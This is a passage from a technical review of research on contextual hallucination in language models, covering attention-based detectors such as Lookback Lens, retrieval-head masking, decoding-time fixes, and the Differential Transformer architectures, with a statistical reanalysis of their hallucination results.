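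Suppose the context has 100 tokens, the model has written 10, and a head puts 60% of its weight on the context. The average weight per context token, C, is 0.6/100, or 0.006. The average per generated token, N, is 0.4/10, or 0.04, so the ratio is 0.006/0.046, or 0.13. A head that weighted all 110 tokens equally would score 0.5. This head scores lower because it puts more weight on each generated token than on each context token, even though most of its total weight is on the context. If it kept the same 60/40 split until the model had written 50 tokens, N would fall to 0.008 and the ratio would rise to 0.43, so the ratio also depends on the length of the output.

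Each token has 1,024 ratios, one for each attention head in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text, multiplies each average by a learned coefficient, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the text is faithful. Chuang and colleagues trained it on the model's news summaries and its answers to questions about documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans in these outputs, and its annotations agreed with human judgement 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries.

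The table shows how well detectors trained on one task worked on the other. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random faithful piece of text above a random hallucinated one, so guessing gives 50%. The detector is given the start and end of each span in the marked-span tests, while in the window tests it scores every run of eight tokens, as it would in real use.

| Detector | Spans, answers → summaries | Spans, summaries → answers | Windows, answers → summaries | Windows, summaries → answers |
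|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states (layer 28) | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Entailment model from Vectara | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |
| Entailment model trained on the same data | 55.1 | 71.0 | 53.0 | 64.9 |

Hidden states are the vectors that pass from layer to layer, and they contain far more information than the attention weights. Lookback Lens did about as well as the hidden-state detector on marked spans. On windows, it did better when transferred to a new task, but the hidden-state detector did better on the task it had trained on (97.3% against 87.1% for question answering). Still, 66% is not much better than guessing, so attention is at best a weak warning sign when nobody has marked the spans.

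The detector also transfers between models. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads and the smaller model has 1,024, so Chuang and colleagues used linear regression to estimate the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. On marked spans, the transferred detector scored 73.5% on summaries and 78.2% on answers, compared with 84.0% and 84.3% for a detector trained on the 13B model. The two models' attention evidently changes in related ways when the text is unfaithful.

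### How well the correlation holds up

Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) retested the published Lookback Lens classifiers in *AggTruth*. They reproduced the transfer from answers to summaries, but the transfer from summaries to answers dropped from the reported 66.0% to 50.6%, which is no better than guessing. Retraining the classifiers with a different prompt raised this only to 52.1%. They point out that Lookback Lens counts the whole prompt as context, including the instructions and the question, which may make it sensitive to changes in wording.

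Their own method adds up only the attention on the passage. It reached 66.0% to 72.4% on the same kinds of transfer with LLaMA-2, and variants of it reached 61% to 85% across four models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the subset of heads that did best on the test sets. They also compared averages directly and found that, for most models and datasets, heads put more total attention on the passage when the text was faithful. This supports the first premise with respect to the amount of attention.

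The relationship between attention to the context and hallucination varies across heads. In Lookback Lens, some heads have negative coefficients, so more attention to the context from those heads counts as evidence of hallucination. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep a response consistent with itself, which requires attending to what the model has already written. The signs of the coefficients are hard to interpret because, as Matys and colleagues found, many heads' measurements rise and fall together. Even so, a method that increased every head's attention to the context might do harm.

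Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether scattered attention predicts errors in clinical summaries. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, they had two models summarize 3,265 doctor–patient conversations and radiology reports. For each generated token, they averaged attention across all heads and layers, added up the weight on each source sentence, and recorded the largest total. A low total means that no single source sentence received much of the attention. They combined the token values into one score per summary sentence and compared these scores with labels from Claude Opus 4.6, which marked about 38% of each model's sentences as not fully supported.

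| How token values were combined | Qwen3-8B (general-purpose) | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 51.8 | 76.7 |
| Maximum | 58.6 | 72.7 |
| Median | 47.6 | 76.3 |
| Minimum | 45.1 | 75.2 |

For the general-purpose model, only the maximum did noticeably better than guessing. A simple check of how closely each summary sentence resembled any source sentence scored 69.7%. The medical model's attention was much more informative, and withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of its sentences raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. Yan and colleagues credit medical fine-tuning, but the two models also come from different generations of the Qwen family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

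Averaging over all heads may also hide a signal that a classifier with a separate coefficient for each head would find. The weak result for Qwen3 therefore doesn't contradict Lookback Lens, but it shows that scattered attention is not a general sign of hallucination. The same averaged weights were much better at identifying which source sentences Qwen3's summaries drew on than at showing whether the summaries reported that material correctly. Their F1 for identifying source sentences was 92.2% on radiology reports and 88.5% on conversations.

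Logical contradictions seem to be especially hard to detect from attention. *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on short stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier one, for example by sending a bald character for a haircut. Lookback Lens had an F1 of 48%, compared with 66% for a method that only counted overlapping words and 75% for a linear classifier on hidden states.

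### Attention can change because the text is wrong

Attention and hallucination could be correlated even if attention never caused an error. A model that is about to invent a detail has nothing in the passage to attend to, so its attention to the passage may drop. The invented words can also change where the model attends as it generates later words.

An experiment by O'Neill and colleagues shows that unfaithful text can produce an unusual attention pattern in whatever model reads it. They had OpenAI models write faithful and unfaithful sentences about news articles, then gave the text to a model from Google's Gemma-2 family. Lookback Lens, applied to the Gemma-2 model's attention, came within 5 to 8 points of a hidden-state classifier whose F1 was 97% to 99%. That attention cannot have caused the errors, because another model had written them. The planted errors were probably easier to detect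 than natural ones.

The order of computation within a single model supports the same conclusion. A transformer computes its attention before software picks the next token, so attention at that step is the same whichever token is picked. The chosen token affects attention only from the next step onwards. Much of the attention that Lookback Lens measures in an eight-token window therefore comes after the window's first wrong word.

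### Switching off retrieval heads

An experiment that changes only attention can show whether misplaced attention causes hallucination. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that copy information from the context into the output. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answered. A head counted as copying a token from the hidden sentence if it attended to that token most while the model was producing the same token. The head's *retrieval score* is the share of the hidden sentence that it copied this way.

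In every model they tested, only about 3% to 6% of heads, which they call *retrieval heads*, had a score above 0.1. Masking the 50 strongest, about 5% of all heads, reduced every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50, while masking random heads had much less effect. In one example, the hidden sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

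Masking retrieval heads also reduced F1 on a more realistic task, answering questions about recent news articles that Mistral-7B-Instruct could not have memorized. F1 fell by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads barely affected performance when the model answered directly from memory.

These experiments show that masking retrieval heads causes contextual hallucination, but not that ordinary hallucinations happen because those heads fail. Masking also removes everything a head contributes, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of attending to the wrong place from the effect of passing on no information.

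Wu and colleagues also looked at errors that occurred without any masking. When a model extracted the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When it invented an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink. The second premise predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only a correlation, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often the pattern occurred. Attention to the first token would also raise the lookback ratio, because that token is part of the prompt. Lookback Lens could therefore count an inactive head as one that is attending to the passage.

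The difference between masking retrieval heads and masking other heads may be smaller for summaries. *DeCoRe* (2024) masked heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct and scored its summaries of BBC articles for factual consistency. Masking more retrieval heads lowered the scores sharply, but masking random heads also lowered them gradually. A summary draws on material throughout an article, so summarizing may depend on more kinds of heads than copying one sentence does.

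### When the model attends to the right passage

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate failures of attention from interference by memory. The study examined LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's responses in RAGTruth, the dataset with human-marked errors, and computed a context score for attention heads and a memory score for feed-forward layers. The context score takes the 10% of context tokens that a head attends to most and measures how similar their final vectors are to the vector of the token being written. The memory score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next word.

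Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The heads most strongly related to hallucination tended to be *copying heads*, whose weights pass a token on largely unchanged. Later feed-forward layers had higher memory scores when the model hallucinated. These results are all correlations. The context score also depends partly on the words the model wrote, so if the model invented something unrelated to the context, the score would fall no matter where the head was attending.

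Sun and colleagues then replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise, and did the same to other heads in the same layers for comparison. In a separate test, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of truthful responses much more than the same changes to the comparison heads and layers did. The first test gives causal evidence that copying heads help produce truthful responses, and the noise disturbed the attention pattern itself instead of removing the heads. But they measured the probability of existing truthful responses and did not count new hallucinations.

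Their most important result for the second premise is in an appendix. They took responses in which the model had hallucinated, split each source document into sections, and found the section with the highest average attention while the model was writing the unsupported words. GPT-4o then judged whether that section contained the information the response had got wrong. It did in 77.5% of cases, so by this measure the model was usually attending to the right section when it made the error.

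That estimate comes from one old model and one automatic judge. It also doesn't rule out attention noise as a cause, because a section can have the highest average attention weight and still receive only a small part of the total. An architecture that gave the right section more weight might help even though the model was already attending to it.

Other studies have also found that models can attend to the right evidence and still give wrong or unsupported answers. In the clinical study, when the medical model's attention picked out exactly the right source sentences for a sentence it wrote, that sentence was still not fully supported 37% of the time. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deeper layers of models that read images attended more to the relevant region than to the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found that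 when models read text from images, their attention to the evidence was almost as strong for wrong answers as for right ones.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one task, a linear classifier could recover the correct value from the final layer in 73.9% of the trials where the model gave a wrong answer, against about 2% by chance. This rules out the explanation that attention never collected the value in those trials. It doesn't prove that the model could have answered correctly, because a classifier can find information that the model has no means of using.

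Attention weights only partly show what a head does, because its output depends on the values too. After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so a head that attends to the full stop at the end of a sentence may be collecting a summary of the sentence. A measure that counts only the weight on the important words would miss this.

The feed-forward layers are another possible source of error. O'Neill and colleagues traced their classifier's signal mainly to a few of these layers and found no consistent contribution from attention heads. They then pushed Gemma-2-2B's hidden state along the direction the classifier had learned. Hallucinations appeared in 86% of the model's summaries at one extreme and 35% at the other. Changing the hidden state therefore affects faithfulness without any direct change to attention, though the setting with fewer hallucinations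 also raised the repetition rate to 84%, which would make the summaries useless.

### Fixes that use attention

If misplaced attention causes many natural errors, correcting it in a trained model should reduce them. Chuang and colleagues' *guided decoding* is often taken as evidence that it does. At each step, the model writes eight continuations of eight tokens each, Lookback Lens scores their attention patterns, and software keeps the one with the best score. The share of BBC article summaries that GPT-4o judged free of hallucinations rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The widely quoted 9.6% reduction is this difference in percentage points. The number of summaries with hallucinations fell by 18.8%, from 510 to 414 in 1,000.

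But guided decoding does not change the model's attention. It chooses between texts that the model would have written anyway, and their attention patterns differ because their words differ. Choosing with Vectara's entailment model, which uses only the text, raised the share to 59.0%. That model was trained on about 731,000 examples, against roughly 1,000 for Lookback Lens, so a detector can learn from attention with little training data. The improvement shows that attention is useful for choosing between texts, but not whether it caused the errors.

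*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) changes attention while the model writes. A classifier estimates the risk of hallucination from recent attention patterns. When the risk is high, the system adds a number b to the attention scores of all context tokens in selected heads, before softmax turns the scores into weights. This multiplies each context token's weight by e^b relative to tokens outside the context. For a head with 60% of its weight on the context, a b of 0.5 would raise that to 0.6 × 1.65 / (0.6 × 1.65 + 0.4), or about 71%.

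Hallucination rates fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across four models and four datasets, including a 4.2-point fall for LLaMA-2-7B on RAGTruth. This is the most direct evidence here that more attention to the context reduces natural hallucinations. However, Sahay and colleagues list a control that adjusts random heads but report no results for it, which is a serious gap. Without those results, the benefit could come from disturbing the model in almost any way, or from copying more of the source, since the overlap between output and context also rose.

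The adjustments were also very small. In the default settings, 16 heads in each layer share a total of at most 1.0, so b averages no more than 0.06. That would raise a head's attention to the context from 60% to about 61.5%. Small changes in many heads may add up, but we would need the random-head results to show it. COMPASS also raises attention to all context tokens by the same factor, so the relevant sentence gets no more attention relative to the irrelevant ones. It tests whether models attend too little to the context, which is a different problem from attention noise.

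Sun and colleagues' fix strengthens the output of copying heads and weakens late feed-forward layers when their detector predicts a hallucination. GPT-4o rated the resulting responses somewhat more truthful. The fix alters two things at once but not where the heads attend, so it supports their account of copying and memory more than the idea of misplaced attention.

### Fixes that leave attention alone

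A new architecture also has to compete with cheaper methods. *Context-aware decoding*, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the model both with and without the context and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

Suppose the passage says that the Forth Bridge opened in 1909, but the model learned 1890 in training. With the passage, the model gives 1890 a score of 3 and 1909 a score of 2.5, so it would answer 1890. Without the passage, the scores are 4 and 0. If α is 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 for 1890 and 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.75 for 1909. The model now answers 1909, as the passage says, without any change to its attention. Running the model again without the passage adds computation for every token. A later version, AdaCAD, makes a larger adjustment when the context changes the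 model's predictions more.

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach and raises the score of every token that appears in the source. One version adds a fixed amount. A second adds more when the context has a greater effect on the prediction, and a third also favours tokens that seem more relevant, judged partly by attention. The table shows results for Llama3-8B. In the first column, the passages contradict what the model remembers, and in the second they agree with it. The last column is an automatic score for the factual consistency of summaries of BBC articles.

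| Method | Passage contradicts memory (accuracy) | Passage agrees with memory (accuracy) | Summary consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 58.5 | 66.8 | 45.8 |
| AdaCAD | 86.5 | 48.4 | 42.8 |
| Boosting, scaled by effect of context | 34.9 | 73.1 | 66.9 |
| Boosting, also weighted by relevance | 32.4 | 73.4 | 55.3 |

AdaCAD is by far the best when the model must override its memory, but boosting is better on the other two tests. Human annotators also rated relevance-weighted boosting as more faithful than AdaCAD (4.31 against 4.03 out of 5) on a mix of news summaries and passages that contradict the model's memory. However, if a passage says that work on a bridge began in 1882 and that the bridge opened in 1890, the simplest version of boosting raises the scores of both years equally, so it can't correct a model that gives 1882 as the opening year.

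The main comparisons don't include the same models with ordinary decoding, so they show which method is better on each task but not how many hallucinations each one removes. Attention seems to add little here, since the consistency score for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles fell only from 94.3 to 93.7 when Zhang and colleagues removed it from the relevance weights.

Further training is another option. Longpre and colleagues nearly eliminated answers from memory in their experiments by adding altered passages to the training data. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) trains a model to prefer its normal responses over those it gives with its retrieval heads masked. This improved performance on long contexts in all four models tested, without changing their architecture.

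Decoding methods need access to a model's token scores, which many commercial services do not provide, but they work on existing models. A new attention mechanism usually requires training a model from scratch. To justify that training, the mechanism should reduce hallucinations more than a decoding method does on an ordinary transformer, or reduce them further when developers combine the two.

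## How differential attention works

Differential attention builds a correction for attention noise into the architecture. Each head computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts part of the second from the first. *Differential Transformer* introduced the design in October 2024, and four of its seven designers released a second version in January 2026. The two mechanisms differ enough that results for one may not hold for the other.

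### The 2024 design

An ordinary head computes one query and one key for each token. A differential head computes two queries, two keys and one value vector of twice the usual length. Its output is

(softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√d))V

Each softmax produces a *map*, the full set of weights that tokens give to one another, and both maps apply to the same values V. The number λ (lambda) sets how much of the second map the head subtracts. All heads in a layer share one λ, which the model computes from four learned vectors:

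λ = exp(a₁ · b₁) − exp(a₂ · b₂) + λ_init

The designers chose this form to keep λ's learning in step with that of the other parameters. If the vectors start near zero, both exponentials are close to 1 and cancel, so λ starts close to the constant λ_init. That constant depends on the layer number l:

λ_init = 0.8 − 0.6 × exp(−0.3 × (l − 1))

The initial value of λ, the weight on the subtracted attention map, is 0.2 in the first layer, 0.36 in the second and 0.76 in the tenth, and it approaches 0.8 in later layers. The first layers therefore start training by subtracting much less than the later ones.

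The weights in each map sum to 1, so after the subtraction they sum to 1 − λ and the head's output shrinks. Output size can also vary a lot between heads. The design therefore normalizes each head separately. It divides the head's output by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies the result by 1 − λ_init. The multiplier keeps the training signal about as strong as in an ordinary transformer, which let the researchers reuse existing training settings.

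A differential head is twice as wide as an ordinary one, so a differential transformer has half as many heads to keep the model the same size. The version with 2.8 billion parameters has 12 heads per layer, compared with 24 in the ordinary transformer used as a baseline. Training was still 6% to 12% slower than the baseline, depending on model size and text length.

*Differential Transformer* compares several versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to find out which parts of the design matter. The table lists each version's loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the word that actually comes next.

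| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 16 heads | 3.087 |
| Ordinary transformer, 8 wider heads | 3.088 |
| Ordinary transformer, 8 wider heads, per-head normalization | 3.086 |
| Differential, 8 heads | 3.062 |
| Differential, λ_init of 0.8 in every layer | 3.065 |
| Differential, no per-head normalization | 3.122 |

Wider heads and normalization made almost no difference to the ordinary transformer, so the improvement seems to come from the subtraction. But without normalization, the model with subtraction was unstable in training and did worse than an ordinary transformer.

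### A worked subtraction

Suppose a model needs the year a bridge opened, and one of its heads can attend to four tokens. Let λ be 0.8.

| Token | First map | Second map | 0.8 × second map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| bridge | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| carries | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| trains | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.04 |

The weights now sum to 0.2. Their absolute values sum to 0.34, and "1890" accounts for about 76% of that, up from 30%.

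Suppose the value of "1890" is (1, 0) and the value of every other token is (0, 1). The first map alone would give an output of (0.30, 0.70), mostly from irrelevant tokens. The subtraction gives (0.26, −0.06). Normalization divides both numbers by their root mean square, about 0.19, which enlarges them to (1.38, −0.32). In a late layer, multiplying by 1 − λ_init, which is about 0.2, then shrinks them back to (0.28, −0.06).

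The example works only because the second map has learned the noise and not the signal. If the two maps were identical, the subtraction would shrink every weight by the same factor and leave the share of "1890" at 30%. If the second map gave 0.55 to "1890" and 0.15 to each of the others, the differences would be −0.14, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.08, and the head would subtract the year's contribution from its output instead of adding it.

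A differential head learns what to subtract only from how well the model predicts the next token, and nothing in the formula requires the second attention map to represent noise. "Differential Transformer" compares the method to noise-cancelling headphones, but headphones have a microphone that picks up the outside sound, while the head has no separate measurement of the noise.

An ordinary head could reach the same 76% by scoring "1890" about 2 higher, but subtraction can reach it with smaller scores. In the trained models, the largest score was 318 in the ordinary transformer and 39 in the differential one. Very large scores make it harder to run a model at low numerical precision, so smaller scores are a practical advantage even if the final attention weights are no better. Differential attention can also give a token negative weight, which an ordinary head cannot do.

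### Noise cancellation or something else

According to *Differential Transformer*, the two maps share much of their noise, so subtracting one from the other removes the shared noise and leaves a sparser pattern, with most of the weight on a few relevant tokens. The paper reports how models distributed their attention while retrieving a fact from a text. When the fact was at the end, the ordinary transformer gave 0.09 of its attention to the fact and 0.49 to irrelevant text, while the differential model gave 0.40 to the fact and 0.01 to irrelevant text.

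This is good evidence that a new architecture can change where attention goes, which is the third of the four premises behind the case for such architectures. It is weaker evidence about how the architecture does so. For example, if the researchers added up the weights with their signs, the 0.01 could partly reflect positive and negative weights cancelling out.

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) examined the mechanism more closely in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*. The original model's weights were not public, so they trained their own differential model with 0.4 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens. Its two attention maps were similar overall but differed more on the 5% of tokens with the most weight. This would be expected if the subtraction cancels noise, since it would remove what the maps share and keep much of what they don't.

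The claim that differential attention is sparser had less support. Except in the lowest layers, the differential model had fewer weights close to zero than an ordinary transformer. Its weights were also more evenly spread, as measured by entropy. The first result is surprising because subtraction makes weights smaller, which should push more of them below any fixed threshold.

But sparse attention can still fall on the wrong words. An ordinary head that puts nearly all its weight on the attention sink counts as very sparse, even though it picks out nothing useful. A differential model could therefore be less sparse than an ordinary one and still give less weight to irrelevant words. Kong and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that the model works by giving almost no weight to most of the text, but they don't rule out some kind of noise cancellation.

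They credit the model's performance to three other properties. One is that a substantial share of tokens received negative weights. A token with negative weight still affects the output, because the head subtracts its value instead of adding it. In one example, the model had to name the person who received something, and it gave negative weight to John, the giver. An ordinary head can only give John a small positive weight, so later steps have to filter him out.

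The heads in the differential transformer also duplicated one another less. Their attention patterns differed from one another more than those in an ordinary transformer, and the heads contributed more evenly to the model's output. Halving the number of heads in an ordinary transformer and doubling their width did not have this effect.

The remaining property is easier optimization. Kong and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, which is how its slope changes as the parameters change. Negative curvature can hinder training, especially early on, and the differential model had much less of it. Holding λ constant instead of learning it removed most of this advantage and made training less stable.

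These observations come from a small model with little training. It averaged 42.9% on 11 standard tests, against 42.4% for an ordinary transformer trained on the same data, and both were close to guessing on some two-choice questions. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. λ was the only property they varied on its own, so the link between negative weights or distinct heads and better performance is still a hypothesis.

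*Differential Transformer* also reports results for 1.4-billion-parameter models, separating tokens that could be predicted from a phrase earlier in the text from all other tokens. With differential attention, loss fell from 0.898 to 0.880 on the repeated phrases and from 3.272 to 3.247 on the rest. If the benefit came only from finding the right place in the context, most of it should appear on the repeated phrases. The proportional gain was larger there (2.0% against 0.8%), but the absolute gain was smaller. Differential attention evidently improves prediction more generally, which fits easier optimization at least as well as it fits noise cancellation.

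*NDT* (2026), which describes a "non-differential" transformer for sentiment analysis, rejects the idea of noise cancellation. It proposes that the two maps specialize in different aspects of the text and that a model should combine them constructively instead of subtracting one from the other.

### Adding a differential step to a trained model

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Kong and colleagues also developed DEX (Differential Extension), which modifies an existing one. Splitting a trained head into two would destroy some of what it had learned, and duplicating every head would be costly. DEX leaves the softmax map alone and changes the head's output O:

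O′ = O − λf(O)

Here f is a learned matrix that transforms the output. DEX applies this step to half of the heads in each layer, choosing those whose attention is most spread out, since they are probably less important. It starts λ at zero so that the model initially behaves as before. A schedule then raises λ and gradually shifts it to a learned value. Starting a learned λ at zero without this schedule did not work, because λ stayed at zero.

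DEX has no second map to subtract, so it is only loosely a form of differential attention. It also gives the model no new abilities in principle, because each layer then multiplies the heads' outputs by another learned matrix, and merging f into that matrix after training would give back an ordinary transformer. Any gain must therefore come from how DEX guides further training.

Kong and colleagues tested it on five Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 887 million tokens of extra training text. Llama-3B's average score on 11 tests rose from 60.2% to 64.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning methods reached at most 61.9% with the same text.

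Most of that lead comes from one test, WSC, in which a model decides what a pronoun refers to. DEX raised the score from 37.5% to 63.5%, which Kong and colleagues attribute to its handling of negative relevance. But many of the other models in their tables score exactly 36.5% on WSC, as they would if they gave the same answer to every question. Giving the opposite answer every time would score 63.5%, the same as DEX. Without WSC, DEX averages 64.3% and LoRA, a common lightweight fine-tuning method, averages 64.4%.

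The retrieval result is more relevant to contextual hallucination. When Llama-3B had to find one of eight similar facts in a long text, DEX raised its accuracy from 66.9% to 78.3%. By an indirect estimate, the share of attention on the answer rose from 0.06 to 0.19. These figures compare DEX with the original Llama, so some of the gain could come from the extra training, which used texts of 32,000 tokens. Kong and colleagues also tested DEX on following instructions and on learning from examples in the prompt, where it gained 0.7 to 3.0 points on three datasets. They did not test whether it reduces hallucination.

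### Version 2

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Transformer V2*, made three changes to suit the design to large commercial models.

Version 2 has twice as many query heads as an ordinary transformer but the same number of key and value heads. Many current models already let several query heads share one set of keys and values. In version 2, the two query heads in each subtraction always share the same keys and values, so their attention maps differ only because their queries differ. After the subtraction, the output is the same size as in an ordinary transformer.

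This change is meant to speed up text generation. When a model writes text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, and reading them takes much of the time. Version 1 reads the values twice and needs custom software. Version 2 reads them once and, according to Ye and colleagues, generates text about as fast as an ordinary transformer. The extra queries need more parameters, so the designers use fewer in other parts of the model.

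Version 2 also replaces the λ shared by all heads in a layer with a separate λ for each token and head. It computes each λ from the token's own vector using a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The new formula is simpler and lets each head subtract a different amount at each token. If a head's two maps are similar and λ is close to 1, the maps nearly cancel and the head contributes almost nothing.

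An ordinary head can't do this because its weights always sum to 1. When nothing in the context is relevant, it often puts those weights on the attention sink. Ye and colleagues report that version 2 can help eliminate sinks. Developers of other models have given heads the same ability by adding gates or an extra term in the softmax.

The last change was to remove the per-head normalization. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens whose values are unrelated, averaging shrinks its output to about 1/90 of the size of a single value. Normalization then multiplies the output by about 90, and Ye and colleagues found that this caused very large gradients and unstable training in big models. Tests of version 1 showed that it needed normalization. Ye and colleagues think version 2 works without it because the value vectors are no longer double width and λ now varies by token.

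Further tests support most of these choices. Loss was higher when the two heads in a pair did not share keys and values, when the model subtracted the second map without scaling it by λ, and when λ had no sigmoid to limit it. An ordinary transformer with 50% more heads, which has as many parameters as version 2, also had a higher loss, so the extra queries alone don't explain the improvement.

Ye and colleagues also point out that an ordinary transformer with twice as many heads could learn to subtract one head's output from another's. The matrix that combines the outputs would only need to give the two heads exactly opposite coefficients. They assume that training rarely finds this solution, so building it in helps. If they are right, negative weights are not really a new ability, and the point about optimization becomes the more important part of Kong and colleagues' explanation.

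In January 2026, Ye and colleagues were still training version 2 models on trillions of tokens. After 1 trillion tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's, so the model gave the correct next token roughly 2% to 3% more probability. Version 1 had a similar advantage of 0.025 in the 1.4-billion-parameter tests, although the models and data differ. Version 2 also had fewer sudden jumps in loss during training than the ordinary transformer.

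Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had not yet tested how efficiently the models learn in later training stages, or how well the models handle long contexts. On their project page, they promised a more formal report once the experiments were complete. The January results do not show whether version 2 hallucinates less, because a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more faithful to its context.

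### Models that use differential attention

Microsoft used version 1 in Phi4-mini-Flash, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The model combines attention layers with state-space layers, which carry the context in a fixed-size running state. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reports "severe loss divergence" during training, which the developers controlled by adding two standard forms of regularization. The divergence is consistent with Ye and colleagues' account of version 1's instability, but the rest of the architecture was also new and could have been the cause.

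Before building their model, the developers compared two 1-billion-parameter models, one with differential attention and one without. The model with differential attention averaged 47.6% on eight retrieval tests, compared with 42.9% for the other, and the two had the same average on ordinary language tests. However, the attention layers that see only nearby text covered 512 tokens in the model with differential attention and 256 in the other, so differential attention may not account for the whole difference in retrieval scores. The model with differential attention also trained 18% more slowly.

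In *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), the Korean company Motif Technologies argued that version 1 wastes capacity by using as many heads for noise as for signal, and that few developers had adopted it for large models for this reason. The company's own Motif 2.6B was one exception. The company proposed having several signal heads share one noise head. It trained five models with about 0.9 billion parameters each and compared them on seven tests. Compared with an equal split, three signal heads per noise head raised the average score by a relative 0.88%, or about a third of a point, while eleven lowered it by a relative 2.01%. Ratios of two and five did slightly worse than an equal split, so the small gain at three could be chance.

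Motif Technologies has since used the idea in a much larger model, described in *Motif 3* (2026). The model has 314 billion parameters and uses 13.2 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 64 signal heads and 16 noise heads. As in version 2, the two kinds share keys and values, and a sigmoid sets λ for each token and signal head. Three out of four layers attend only to nearby text.

In tests with models of about 10 billion parameters, this design reached a loss of 3.2 with 9.2% fewer training tokens than a widely used form of attention that compresses keys and values. It also includes a gate on each head's output, so some of the reduction may come from the gate rather than the subtraction. Motif 3 scores well on the hallucination benchmark AA-Omniscience, but this tests recall of facts from training and whether a model declines to answer when unsure. The company also trained Motif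 3 to decline questions it couldn't answer reliably. The score therefore can't show whether differential attention makes the model more faithful to a text it is given.

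## Whether the Differential Transformer hallucinates less

*Differential Transformer* reports what seems to be the only published experiment comparing contextual hallucination in a differential transformer and an ordinary one trained the same way. The differential model did better on all six datasets, and the overall gap is too large to be explained by which examples the researchers used. But the result comes from one pair of small models, and the experiment can't show whether better-placed attention produced it.

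### The experiment

Both are base models with about 2.8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The researchers trained each on 350 billion tokens from the same mix of text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, with the same settings except for the number of attention heads. The models summarized documents from three datasets and answered questions about documents from three others. GPT-4o then marked each response as either accurate and free of hallucinations or not. The table shows how many of the 100 responses from each model on each dataset passed.

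| Dataset | Task | Ordinary | Differential | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | summarize a BBC article | 44 | 53 | 1.3 |
| CNN/DM | summarize a CNN or Daily Mail story | 32 | 41 | 1.3 |
| MultiNews | summarize several news articles together | 42 | 61 | 2.7 |
| Qasper | answer a question about a research paper | 28 | 39 | 1.6 |
| HotpotQA | answer a question from several documents | 36 | 46 | 1.4 |
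| 2WikiMQA | answer a question from several documents | 29 | 36 | 1.1 |

Across all six datasets, the ordinary model passed 211 times out of 600 (35%) and the differential model 276 times (46%). Failed responses fell by about a sixth, from 389 to 324.

### How much could be chance

*Differential Transformer* gives no margins of error for these results, but the totals are enough to calculate them. If the two models' responses are independent samples, the size of a gap relative to its standard error is

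z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, p is their average and n is the number of responses per model. For MultiNews this is 0.19 / √(2 × 0.515 × 0.485 / 100), or 2.7. A gap passes the usual 5% threshold if z is above 1.96, and MultiNews is the only dataset where it does.

With 100 responses per model, the test is too small to detect an improvement reliably, so the other five results are not evidence against one. If the true improvement were 10 points on every dataset, a test of this size would pass the threshold only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 400 responses per model.

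The gap across the pooled datasets is 10.8 points (95% interval about 5 to 16 points, z = 3.8). The result doesn't depend on MultiNews, since z is still 3.0 without it. So if the researchers ran the same two models on new examples from these datasets, the differential model would very probably pass more often again.

A paired test would be better. Both models presumably worked on the same documents, and some documents are hard for any model. McNemar's test removes this shared difficulty by using only the documents on which the two verdicts differ:

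z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

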